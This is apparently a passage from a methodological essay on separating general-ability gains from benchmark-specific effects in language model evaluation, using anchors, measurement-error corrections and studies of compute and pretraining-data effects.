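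Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, state exactly what is uncertain. Add any number to the rise in ability, subtract that number times the loading from each direct effect, and the model predicts the same data. In the example, all of these explanations fit equally well:

| Rise in ability | Direct effect on A | On B | On C | On D | Total size of direct effects |
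|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.63 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1.17 | −0.60 | −0.53 | −0.47 | 0 | 1.60 |

Testing more models would not rule out even the last row, where all of D's gain came through ability. Chen and colleagues' model assumes that the loadings are the same in both groups, and even unlimited data on three or more questions would leave this one number undetermined. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) explains that if a recipe can change the loadings too, the unit of ability is also uncertain.

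The ratio of gain to loading is 0.67 higher for D than for A in every row of the table, so this difference does not depend on the choice of explanation. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's tests detect such differences. A difference means that the recipe directly affected at least one of the two benchmarks, but we can't tell which one from the difference alone.

### Anchors and sparse direct effects

The evaluator needs an assumption from outside the data to choose between these explanations. One option is to assume that training has no direct effect on a particular benchmark. Psychometricians call a question used this way an anchor. If A is an anchor, its gain of 0.45 came entirely through ability, so ability rose by 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.50, and the direct effect on D must be 0.40.

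A good anchor also needs a high loading. A puzzle that no developer has trained a model on would still be a poor anchor if it had little to do with the ability. If each gain has a standard error of 0.10, the estimated rise in ability has a standard error of 0.11 when the anchor's loading is 0.9, and 0.33 when it is 0.3.

Choosing the wrong anchor gives a precise but false answer. Wallin and Huang imagine a test with five questions, where the direct effects are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst uses the fifth question as the anchor, the estimated effects become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher than it is. The three unbiased questions now look biased, and the most biased question looks unbiased. Both sets of estimates fit the data equally well, so the analyst can't detect the error from the fit. An analyst can make any single question appear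 unbiased by using it as the anchor, so it is safer to have several anchors that agree.

If evaluators can't identify an anchor, they can assume that direct effects are rare. Chen and colleagues choose the explanation with the smallest total size of direct effects. In the table, that explanation is the correct one, with a total of 0.40. When all loadings are equal, this method amounts to estimating the rise in ability from the median gain, which a few unusual benchmarks barely affect. When loadings differ, the estimate is a median of the ratios of gain to loading, with more weight on benchmarks with higher loadings. The method is sure to work if the benchmarks without direct effects account for more than half of the total loading, as A, B and C do here, with 2.4 out of 3.0.

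The rule can fail if developers target most of the battery. Suppose a recipe raises ability by 0.5 and also directly raises B, C and D by 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24. The ratio of gain to loading is then 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, C and D. Someone applying the rule would conclude that ability rose by 0.9 and that the recipe directly lowered A by 0.36.

Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to educational testing, where experts review a small number of suspect questions and can revise or remove them. This justification is less convincing for public AI benchmarks, because developers know which ones their customers and rivals pay attention to. Direct effects may therefore be the norm in a popular set of benchmarks. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF without known anchors as an unsolved problem.

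### Random error inflates direct effects

Even with valid anchors, an estimate of ability contains random error, which makes the direct effect look too large. Using the same scores twice has the opposite effect. The usual method is to estimate how strongly D's score depends on estimated ability among models with the same recipe, then multiply this slope by the average rise in ability.

Random error in the ability estimates flattens the slope. Reliability is the share of the variance in estimated ability that comes from real differences in ability. If reliability is 0.8, the slope falls from 0.60 to 0.48, and the estimated indirect effect of a 0.5 rise in ability falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The method counts the missing 0.06 as part of the direct effect, so the direct effect on D would appear to be 0.46 instead of 0.40 under the mixed recipe, and 0.06 instead of zero under the general recipe.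 *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations in which random error in the mediator also made the mediated effect look too small.

The bias can be much worse in a controlled experiment than on a leaderboard. Suppose ability has a variance of 1 across a leaderboard and the error in its estimate has a variance of 0.25, so the reliability is 0.8. A laboratory's runs of one recipe may have similar abilities, with a variance of only 0.05. With the same error variance, the reliability among those runs would be 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.25), or about 0.17, and a true indirect effect of 0.30 would be estimated as about 0.05.

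Fu and Green show how to correct the slope with an instrument, a third variable that is related to ability but not to the errors in the measures. Another benchmark can serve as the instrument. In the example, a simple regression of D's scores on A's gives a slope of 0.54, although the true ratio of their loadings is 0.67. Using B as the instrument, the evaluator divides B's correlation with D (0.48) by its correlation with A (0.72) and gets 0.67. Error in A no longer biases the slope because it is unrelated to B. Like factor analysis, this method requires uncorrelated remainders.

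A recipe that acts only through ability can also serve as an instrument, even when the remainders of A and D are correlated. The *Mendelian randomisation* simulations used genetic variants as instruments. This greatly reduced the bias from random error, but variants only weakly linked to the exposure gave biased results.

### Many measurements of a hidden mediator

Yadav, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates*, study a mediator that researchers can only measure indirectly. Their motivating example is oxidative stress, a type of chemical damage that might link depression to cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease. It may affect chemical marks at many sites on a person's DNA, which researchers can measure. As in the factor model, each measurement is a loading times the latent variable, plus an error, but the outcome is a separate variable.

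With a fixed number of measurements, the data generally do not determine the direct and indirect effects unless researchers add strong restrictions, because the measurement errors do not average out and they distort the relationships used to calculate the effects. As the number of measurements grows, a suitable weighted average keeps the signal that the measurements share, while the errors cancel. Yadav and colleagues prove that the calculated effects then approach the true ones, with an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of measurements.

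Their method splits the cases in half. It uses principal components from one half to choose the weights, runs the mediation regressions on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. In simulations with 500 to 2,500 cases and 500 to 5,000 measurements, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. Extracting too many components did little harm, but extracting far too few could cause persistent bias.

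Yadav and colleagues also applied the method to 649 people, measured at 3,206 DNA sites. People with more depressive symptoms scored 3.62 points higher on an 85-point scale of cognitive impairment. The estimated direct effect was 3.59 points, and the indirect effect was only 0.04 (95% interval −0.51 to 0.49). They caution that mediation could still occur through processes that these sites do not capture. Similarly, a small indirect effect on a programming benchmark might mean only that the rest of the battery measured the wrong ability.

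A battery of six benchmarks is far from meeting their conditions. If an evaluator studies one benchmark and estimates ability from the other five, each with a loading of 0.75, the reliability of that estimate would be about 0.87, so an indirect effect of 0.30 would be estimated as 0.26. With 50 such benchmarks, the reliability would be 0.98 and the estimated effect almost correct. Adding more questions to the same five benchmarks would help less, because their scores would still partly reflect skills that only one benchmark requires. Yadav and colleagues' confidence intervals also rely on many more measurements than cases, whereas the table Jin and colleagues analysed has six benchmarks and 4,576 models.

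Using thousands of individual questions would solve the problem of having too few measurements, but not the other problems. The theory allows only limited correlation between errors, and questions from one benchmark share a topic, a format and a marking procedure, all of which can correlate their errors. An analyst could treat the benchmark-specific abilities in Hardy and colleagues' bifactor structure as additional mediators, but drills for benchmark D might then act through the ability specific to D, and the method would count their effect as indirect.

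The theory also assumes that the treatment does not affect the measurement errors. For benchmarks, every question the evaluator uses to estimate ability must therefore be an anchor, which means the recipe has no direct effect on it. Thousands of questions from benchmarks that developers had targeted would give a precise but biased estimate of ability.

Fu and Green have a simpler aim: to estimate a treatment's effect on the latent variable itself. Six benchmarks are enough for their method, but they too assume that the treatment affects the measures only through the latent variable. They also assume that one subject's treatment doesn't affect another's results, which could be false if a laboratory trained one model on another's output. Finally, the measures must rise linearly with the latent variable, and single right-or-wrong answers do not. In their simulations, the relationship became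 more linear as the number of questions added together rose from 5 to 20.

### Comparing the designs

No single design solves all of these problems:

| Design | Using the same scores twice | Trade-off between ability and direct effects | Random error in estimated ability | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark | Solved for that benchmark | Remains | Remains | Remain |
| Split battery | Solved for benchmarks outside the estimate | Remains | Correctable | Remain |
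| Anchor tasks | Solved | Solved if the anchors are valid | Remains | Remain |
| Randomised training runs | Remains | Remains | Remains | Solved for the recipe, but not for ability |
| Comparison within one base model | Remains | Remains | Often worse | Partly solved |

Developers may already have worked on a benchmark that is held out from the ability estimate. Leaving D out of the estimate also does not remove the direct effects of training on A, B and C. Benchmark E can serve as an anchor because the developers had not worked on it. Under the mixed recipe, dividing E's gain of 0.40 by its loading of 0.8 gives the correct rise in ability of 0.50. Under the drill recipe, E does not gain, which correctly implies no rise in ability. The evaluator would need to estimate E's loading from models that also had no special training for it.

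With a split battery, the evaluator estimates ability separately from two sets of benchmarks and can use one estimate as an instrument for the other. The evaluator can also compare the two estimates. Under the mixed recipe, the estimated rise in ability is 0.50 from benchmarks A and B and 0.81 from C and D. This difference reveals a direct effect but not which pair contains it. The sets should consist of different benchmarks with different formats, because if an evaluator split each benchmark's questions in half, the same drills would raise scores on both halves, and the two estimates would agree but be wrong.

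When laboratories choose their own training recipes, a factor that their models' scores share may reflect budgets or data as much as ability. No choice of benchmarks can solve this problem, but randomly assigning the recipes addresses it. *De-confounding causal inference using latent multiple-mediator pathways* (Yuan and Qu, 2023) uses variation shared among several mediators, the treatment and the outcome as a proxy for a hidden common cause. An analyst could therefore treat the same factor as the mediator or as a confounder, and the fit of the factor model would not settle which was right.

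The obstacle to randomised training runs is their cost. Fu and Green give an example of choosing between more subjects and more measures. A researcher with 500 subjects and one measure has another $5,000 to spend, at $10 for each new subject and $1,000 for each new measure. The best use of the money is to add 400 subjects and one measure if the measure is reliable, or 300 subjects and two measures if it is unreliable.

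For language models, by contrast, a training run usually costs far more than another benchmark. Suppose a laboratory divides 20 runs equally between two recipes. Among runs of the same recipe, ability has a variance of 0.05, and each benchmark has a loading of 0.75 and an error variance of 0.44. By Fu and Green's formula, the standard error of the rise in ability is 0.20 with 5 benchmarks and 0.11 with 50. It would stay above 0.10 with any number of benchmarks because ability varies between runs, so reducing it further would require more runs.

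Randomising several treatments can also help with hidden common causes of ability and score. Li and colleagues show that this can work if the treatments' effect on the mediator is more complex than their direct effect on the outcome, for example if the first follows a curve and the second a straight line. For training, this would mean assuming that ability levels off as the amount of training increases, while direct effects on the score keep growing steadily. This assumption is hard to defend because drills for one benchmark probably have diminishing returns too.

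If an evaluator fine-tunes copies of one base model, differences in pretraining cannot bias the comparison. The evaluator can also estimate loadings from models that share that base, which matters because Jin and colleagues found different components for different base models. However, the copies may differ so little in ability that random error dominates. The design cannot test changes to pretraining, and its results may not apply to other base models. Comparing several base models can show more about causes, but only with additional assumptions.

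These designs work best together. A laboratory could randomly choose which copies of one base model receive a post-training recipe, measure the change in ability with several new tasks in different formats, and estimate the loadings from separate runs. If it doubts that its anchors are free of direct effects, it can calculate how much its conclusion depends on that assumption. Suppose A is the anchor, but the recipe may have directly raised or lowered its score by up to 0.05. The rise in ability is then between 0.44 and 0.56, and the direct effect on D is between 0.37 and 0.43. The direct effect on D would be zero only if the recipe had directly lowered A's score by 0.60.

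## Does pretraining compute work through one general ability?

Developers do not aim extra pretraining compute at any particular benchmark, so it is a good candidate for an intervention that works through a general ability. Pretraining compute also varies by a factor of nearly 50,000 across the models that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compare in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

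### Three equations from compute to scores

Ruan and colleagues link compute to scores with three equations. Written in terms of success instead of error, they are:

capabilities = family's rate × log(compute) + family's starting level

benchmark score = benchmark's weights × capabilities

log-odds of success on a new task = task's weights × capabilities + constant

"Capabilities" here means a short list of numbers, in practice a model's scores on the first three principal components. Model families differ in rate and starting level but share the same weights.

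The last two equations contain no term for compute or family, so this is a structural model with three mediators and no direct effects.

The researchers estimate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters, used 4.6 times as much compute but scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for the small Llama-2. In the equations, BLOOM's family converts compute into capability less efficiently than Llama-2's.

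Within each family, the first component rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), even in families trained mainly on code or on many languages. This pattern is hard to attribute to chance because it appears in family after family, though one family alone would be weak evidence. Llama-2, for example, has only three models, and three random points would give an R² above 0.9 about one time in five. The second and third components also tend to follow straight lines, though less closely.

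The capabilities also predict scores on tasks outside the original battery. Using only weaker models, the researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agentic tasks. They tried using one to four components, and three gave the most reliable predictions, so the first component alone leaves out information that helps predict scores.

Two of their published formulas make it possible to check whether compute acts only through the first component. The formulas give these changes in log-odds:

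| Task | Ten times more Llama-2 compute | One more unit of first component | One more unit of second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | +2.00 | +6.74 | −3.22 |
| Answering questions in Persian | +2.32 | +2.86 | +3.18 |

If compute acted only through the first component, the two rows would give inconsistent estimates of how much ten times more compute raises it: 2.00 ÷ 6.74, or 0.30, from the first row and 2.32 ÷ 2.86, or 0.81, from the second. If we ignore the third component, which has smaller weights, the rows agree when ten times more compute raises the first component by about 0.45 and the second by about 0.32. These are rough figures from a family of three models, but they suggest that compute moved the second component substantially.

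### A single rising boundary

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what score a developer can expect to reach after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain the base model. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and evaluated about 2,400 more models themselves. The six benchmarks cover instruction following, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, two kinds of reasoning, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

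For each benchmark, they estimate a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should fall below:

boundary = floor + range ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × log compute)))

The fitting procedure penalises the curve about 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it. This pushes the curve towards the top of the data without letting the single best model determine it, which matters because some scores are extreme outliers. One fine-tuned version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%.

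Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries by fitting them to models from one period and applying them to models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, where later models often exceeded the boundary.

They then applied the method to principal components of the six benchmarks. The first three components explained about 95% of the variance. The boundary clearly rose with compute only for the first component and was almost flat for the second and third. They suggest that progress from compute is concentrated along a single dominant axis.

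### Why the two results differ

Ruan and colleagues analyse each model family separately, and R² measures how well a line fits, whether it rises or falls. If the second component rose with compute in half the families and fell in the other half, every family could have a high R² while the boundary across all models stayed flat. Zhang and colleagues also study post-trained models. The highest values of a component may belong to models whose fine-tuning favoured particular benchmarks, regardless of how much compute was used to train their base models.

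The lower components may not measure the same thing in the two studies. Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks include a programming test, which dominates their third component. Zhang and colleagues' six benchmarks include an instruction-following test but no programming test.

The method could also partly explain the flat boundaries. Zhang and colleagues don't allow the slope *b* to be negative, which makes sense for a benchmark score. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because reversing all its weights leaves the explained variance unchanged. If they kept the same restriction for components, a component that fell steadily with compute would get a flat boundary, but reversing its sign would give it a rising one.

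A single ability can also produce more than one component when benchmarks differ in difficulty. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of −2 and 2. As ability rises from −2 to 0 to 2, accuracy rises from 50% to 88% to 98% on the easy benchmark and from 2% to 12% to 50% on the hard one. The gap grows from 48 points to 76, then shrinks to 48. A component that contrasts easy and hard benchmarks would therefore rise with compute in a family of weak models, fall in a family of strong ones, and have no clear trend overall.

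This could account for both results without a second ability. Ruan and colleagues note that scores on some common-sense tests level off early, while weak models stay near chance on MMLU and mathematical word problems. They computed their components from raw accuracies, so the second component's response in Llama-2 may partly reflect this difference in difficulty. Repeating both analyses on log-odds, with a correction for guessing, would help settle the question.

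### Compute may define the factor

In both studies, the first component rises with compute, but this may follow from how the component is computed. The first component is the direction in which models differ most, and these models differ greatly in compute. Ruan and colleagues also did not rescale the benchmarks before extracting components, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores got more weight. Those benchmarks probably include the ones whose scores change most with compute.

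Suppose benchmarks A to D tested four separate skills, linked only because compute improves each one. If the logarithm of compute correlated with the four scores at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, factor analysis would still find one strong factor, with loadings equal to those four correlations. Scores on A and B, for example, would correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Raising log compute by half a standard deviation would then raise the scores by 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. These gains are the same as under the general recipe and are proportional to the loadings. Compute would pass the proportionality test even though compute raised every score directly, because the supposed ability would just be compute itself.

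To avoid this problem, an evaluator has to estimate the loadings from models trained with the same amount of compute. In the example, the four skills would be uncorrelated among such models, and the factor would disappear. If a factor remained, the evaluator could check whether the gains from extra compute were proportional to its loadings. They might not be, because differences in compute would not have affected the loadings. Even if the gains were proportional, it would not be entirely clear what the factor was, since models with equal compute also differ in their data.

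### What remains after removing model size

Kearns made part of this comparison, using parameter count instead of compute. He analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that an S-shaped function of parameter count could predict.

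Model size therefore explains some of the correlation between task scores, but probably not most of it. Compute could explain more, because models of similar size can differ widely in training compute. The smallest Llama-3 model in Ruan and colleagues' data used nearly nine times as much compute as the smallest Llama-2, although the two are almost the same size. The remaining correlation may also have causes other than ability. For example, a botched fine-tuning run could lower a model's scores on every task at once.

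Kearns then combines scaling laws with factor analysis in what he calls the structured capabilities model:

capability = weight × log(parameters) + other influences

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

The transformed score is the log-odds of success after correcting for guessing. The model has no direct path from size to any task, so it is an untested assumption of the model that size acts only through the capabilities. Kearns says the model does not support causal conclusions.

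On raw scores and with size left out, an ordinary factor model gave a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The structured model gave three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as support for his view that the general factor is a stand-in for scale.

His other results make this hard to accept. A model that used transformed scores but left out size divided the variance in almost the same way, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so transforming the scores was enough to split the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the variance in that factor.

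Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted its highest scores, using capabilities estimated from the other 18 tasks. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.64). But size alone did worse than the structured model on all 19 tasks, so scores on the other tasks help predict the hidden one better than size alone can. This is some evidence for shared abilities beyond scale, though shared training data could produce the same result.

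*Sloth* (2024) also assumes that scale affects benchmark scores through latent skills. It predicts performance from a model's parameter count and training set size, and pools information across benchmarks and model families. The estimated skills can help predict performance on coding and emotional intelligence tasks.

*Sloth* derives rules for how best to scale each skill, which matters because developers can divide the same compute differently between parameters and tokens. By Ruan and colleagues' formula, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training a 14-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. If one skill benefits more from parameters and another from tokens, these two runs will improve different skills. Adding compute is then not a single intervention, and an evaluator would have to estimate the effects of parameters and tokens separately.

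### Tasks that respond differently to scale

Some of the scores that Ruan and colleagues collected are hard to explain with one ability. In the Pythia family, the largest model was trained with about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 27% to 70%, but accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 48% to 33%. In the Qwen1.5 family, 180 times as much compute raised accuracy on both tests, from 49% to 86% on HellaSwag and from 38% to 60% on TruthfulQA.

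An S-shaped link can shrink a gain but not reverse it, so if both benchmarks have positive loadings on one ability, a rise in that ability cannot explain the Pythia results. TruthfulQA covers things that many people get wrong, and models may learn these misconceptions from their training text before they learn to reject them. More compute would then make their answers worse at first.

Zhang and colleagues compare the effect of model size on MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro. For each benchmark, they model the log-odds of the attainable score as a function of size and release date, and let the effect of size change over time. The size effect below is the change in log-odds for each unit of log parameters:

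| Benchmark | Size effect, earliest models | Size effect, latest models | Attainable with 13 billion parameters, earliest | Attainable with 13 billion parameters, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.47 | 15% | 52% |

They conclude that model size still limits performance on knowledge-intensive tasks, while small models can nearly reach the top scores on mathematics. This is right when performance is measured by accuracy. Assuming natural logarithms, the latest estimates imply that going from 13 to 130 billion parameters would raise the attainable score from 94% to about 99% on MATH Level 5, and from 52% to about 76% on MMLU-Pro. But in log-odds, size has a larger effect on mathematics. The accuracy gain there is small because the score is already close to 100%.

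A better test is whether model size and progress over time raise two benchmarks in the same ratio, as they must if both act only through the same ability. Among the latest models, size raises the log-odds on MATH Level 5 about 1.6 times as much as on MMLU-Pro. At a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, progress over time raised the log-odds by 6.2 on MATH Level 5 and 1.8 on MMLU-Pro, a ratio of 3.4. Adjusting for guessing, if it gives 10% on MMLU-Pro, changes the ratios to about 1.5 and 2.3, which are closer but still different.

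Size and the other improvements therefore probably did not work through a single ability. The figures are imprecise because the earliest scores are so close to the floor, and we cannot tell from them whether size or the other improvements had the more task-specific effect. Changes in post-training are a likely reason mathematics improved so much at a fixed size. If so, the mismatch would not be evidence against a general effect of size.

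Zhang and colleagues also found that leading commercial models' scores on graduate-level science questions rose clearly with compute, but their scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition did not. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, only MMLU scores still rose clearly with compute in the later periods. A task-specific effect could produce these patterns, but so could a general ability if models had nearly solved the other benchmarks or had seen their answers in training.

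### Pretraining loss as a mediator

Researchers have to infer a latent ability from benchmark scores, but they can directly measure pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting the next token. A common scaling law, which Ruan and colleagues describe, relates it to the two ingredients of compute:

loss = *a* ÷ parameters^α + *b* ÷ tokens^β + *e*

Here *e* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. Loss is measured on ordinary text, so an evaluator can use it as a mediator without using the benchmark scores twice. Random error is also less of a problem, because loss is an average that can cover a very large number of tokens.

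If compute acts only through loss, models with the same loss should have the same expected scores, however much compute was used to train them. Testing this requires models that reach the same loss in different ways, such as a small model trained on many tokens and a large one trained on fewer. In a series where every larger model also trains for longer, loss and compute are so closely correlated that their effects are almost impossible to separate.

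Some controlled experiments support the idea that pretraining compute works through one general ability. Snell and colleagues found that, at the same pretraining loss, fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence by about the same amount in models of three sizes. This is consistent with size mattering little once loss is known, although all three models came from one family.

Loss is a less reliable guide to benchmark scores themselves. Du and colleagues found that scores on some tasks don't rise until loss falls below a threshold, so loss can improve for some time before those scores do. Zhang and colleagues note that benchmark scores are often weakly related to loss, partly because models differ in their data and architecture.

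Comparing loss between model families is even harder, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how each model divides that text into tokens. Benchmark scores are easier to compare, which is one reason Ruan and colleagues built their capability measures from them.

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so it could predict every benchmark score perfectly even if compute worked through several separate abilities. Suppose half the text is code and half is prose. Lowering the loss on either half by 0.2 lowers the average by 0.1, but the two changes would probably help with different benchmarks. If extra compute lowers both losses at similar rates, the average can predict programming and reading scores well even though separate skills produce them.

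## Does the choice of pretraining data raise scores by task-specific routes?

Researchers can test the effect of pretraining data by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens and changing only the text. Differences in scale then cannot explain why one model does better on trivia and another on science questions. The researchers also decide which model gets which text, so a laboratory's budget or skill cannot influence both the choice of data and the scores. Comparisons of existing models lack both of these controls.

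Cleaner or more varied pretraining text could teach a model more per token and so raise a general ability, rather than acting directly on single tasks. The evidence for either route is which benchmarks gain, and by how much relative to one another.

### Choosing text that resembles a benchmark

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) selected pretraining text for its similarity to benchmark questions. They converted the questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. They ranked the documents by similarity to each question, and scored each document by its best rank for any question. They then trained a simple classifier to predict these scores for a much larger collection of web text, and kept the top 10% of it. They used only the benchmarks' training questions, and using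 the test questions instead made almost no difference to the results.

In one experiment, they targeted ten standard benchmarks one at a time, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens for each. The table covers five of them: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), TriviaQA (factual questions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). It shows the change in score, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on unfiltered text from the same collection.

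| Benchmark targeted | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +12.4 | +2.0 | −7.9 | −8.4 | +0.3 |
| HellaSwag | +1.3 | +5.4 | −3.0 | −18.1 | +0.6 |
| LAMBADA | −7.9 | −3.0 | +4.3 | −8.2 | +2.2 |
| TriviaQA | +4.7 | −5.7 | −4.2 | +15.1 | −2.7 |
| WinoGrande | −2.0 | +3.7 | +4.5 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| All ten together | +10.7 | +3.8 | +2.8 | +6.7 | +2.6 |

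Mizrahi and colleagues also trained ten models on one recipe with different starting values and data orders. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag to 1.2 on WinoGrande, so most of the changes in the table are too large to be due to chance.

Pretraining on text that resembles TriviaQA raised scores on TriviaQA and lowered them on HellaSwag, while pretraining on text that resembles HellaSwag did the reverse. As with the Pythia results, a single ability that raises scores on both benchmarks cannot explain this, so the choice of text must have affected scores through more than one route.

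However, some of the routes helped on more than one benchmark. The model trained on text resembling WinoGrande scored 75.7% on LAMBADA, about the same as the 75.5% from targeting LAMBADA. Training on text resembling SciQ, another set of science questions, raised the ARC-Challenge score to 51.2%, compared with 51.4% from targeting ARC-Challenge.

Targeting all ten benchmarks together improved scores on all ten. To see whether the improvement was general, Mizrahi and colleagues trained models on ten times as many tokens and also tested them on 39 other benchmarks. Targeting the original ten raised the average on those ten from 63.3% to 66.5%, but the average on the other 39 stayed at 44.2%. Among those 39, scores rose 3.5 points in language understanding and fell 1.7 points in symbolic problem solving.

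They compared this with DCLM-Baseline, a filter that selects text resembling simple explanations from Reddit and examples written for training assistants. DCLM-Baseline raised the average on the ten benchmarks less, to 64.8%, but the average on the other 39 more, to 46.3%. The same reversal appeared when they repeated the comparison with a second collection of web text, Nemotron-CC. If a single ability explained all the scores, the more able model would have the higher average on both sets of benchmarks. The reversal is evidence against that explanation, and this evidence does not depend on estimates of the loadings.

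### Comparing better data with more compute

Better data might still improve the same ability that extra compute does, while also affecting some scores directly. Mizrahi and colleagues express gains from data as compute multipliers, which offers a way to examine this. If a model trained on filtered text matches the score of a model trained on unfiltered text with three times as much compute, the multiplier is 3.

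Suppose compute and data both affect scores only through one ability. If filtering the data raises that ability as much as tripling the compute, the two changes produce the same expected score on every benchmark, because each score depends only on ability. The compute multiplier for filtering must therefore be 3 on every benchmark. We can make this prediction without estimating loadings or making assumptions about floors, ceilings or the shape of the link function.

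To estimate the multipliers, the researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 versions of the data, using between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations. These are some of the results for Nemotron-CC:

| Benchmark | DCLM-Baseline filter | Targeting the 39 other benchmarks | Targeting the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 3.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| MMLU | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
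| LAMBADA | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| HellaSwag | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The multipliers vary widely between benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, training on text selected to resemble the 39 other benchmarks was as effective as training on unfiltered text with six times as much compute. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the selected text was worse than unfiltered text. The DCLM-Baseline filter also had uneven effects, although it does not select text by its similarity to particular benchmarks. Small differences between multipliers would mean little, because each is an average over a range of scores and the true multiplier could change with the amount of compute, but a range from 0.4 to 6.6 is hard to explain that way.

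At least one of data and compute therefore affected scores partly by routes other than a single common ability. The multipliers alone do not establish which had the more task-specific effects. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that data selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as with science facts, and least when it is spread through ordinary text. That would explain why WinoGrande benefits so little.

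### Equal loss, unequal scores

If pretraining loss were the only mediator, models with the same loss would do equally well on a benchmark even if they had learned from different text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections of text, one of which was entirely code. For each collection, they related a model's pretraining loss to its loss on other material:

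test loss = *K* × (pretraining loss − lowest pretraining loss)^κ + lowest test loss

The test loss on a benchmark measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers. *K* and *κ* are fitted constants, and the lowest losses are estimates of the loss that a model of unlimited size would reach if trained on unlimited text from that collection.

Among models trained on the same collection of text, one number predicted the loss on many tasks, but the lowest test loss depended on the collection. Models trained on English web text improved less and less at predicting code as their pretraining loss fell, and their extrapolated curves levelled off well above the loss that training on code would reach. If these extrapolations are right, more compute cannot fully make up for missing types of text.

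Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured each model's pretraining loss on its own type of text, so a low loss might only mean that the text was easy to predict. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, avoided this problem by testing models on the same held-out text. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to see which changes moved the curve relating loss on this text to benchmark loss. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, moved it only slightly, and changing model size, context length or optimiser settings had almost no effect.

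One of their comparisons comes close to holding loss fixed. Two Llama models with 417 million parameters had each seen about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other from C4, a broader web collection. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five types of held-out text, but their losses on benchmark answers differed (lower is better):

| Benchmark | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
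|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| PIQA | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Average | 4.04 | 4.78 |

Excluding MMLU reduces the gap in the average from 0.74 to 0.16. The MMLU result may partly reflect the answer format. If the answers were the letters A to D, as in the usual version of the test, assigning them equal probability would give a loss of 1.39. The C4 model's loss of 5.33 would then mean that it had not learned to answer with one of the four letters.

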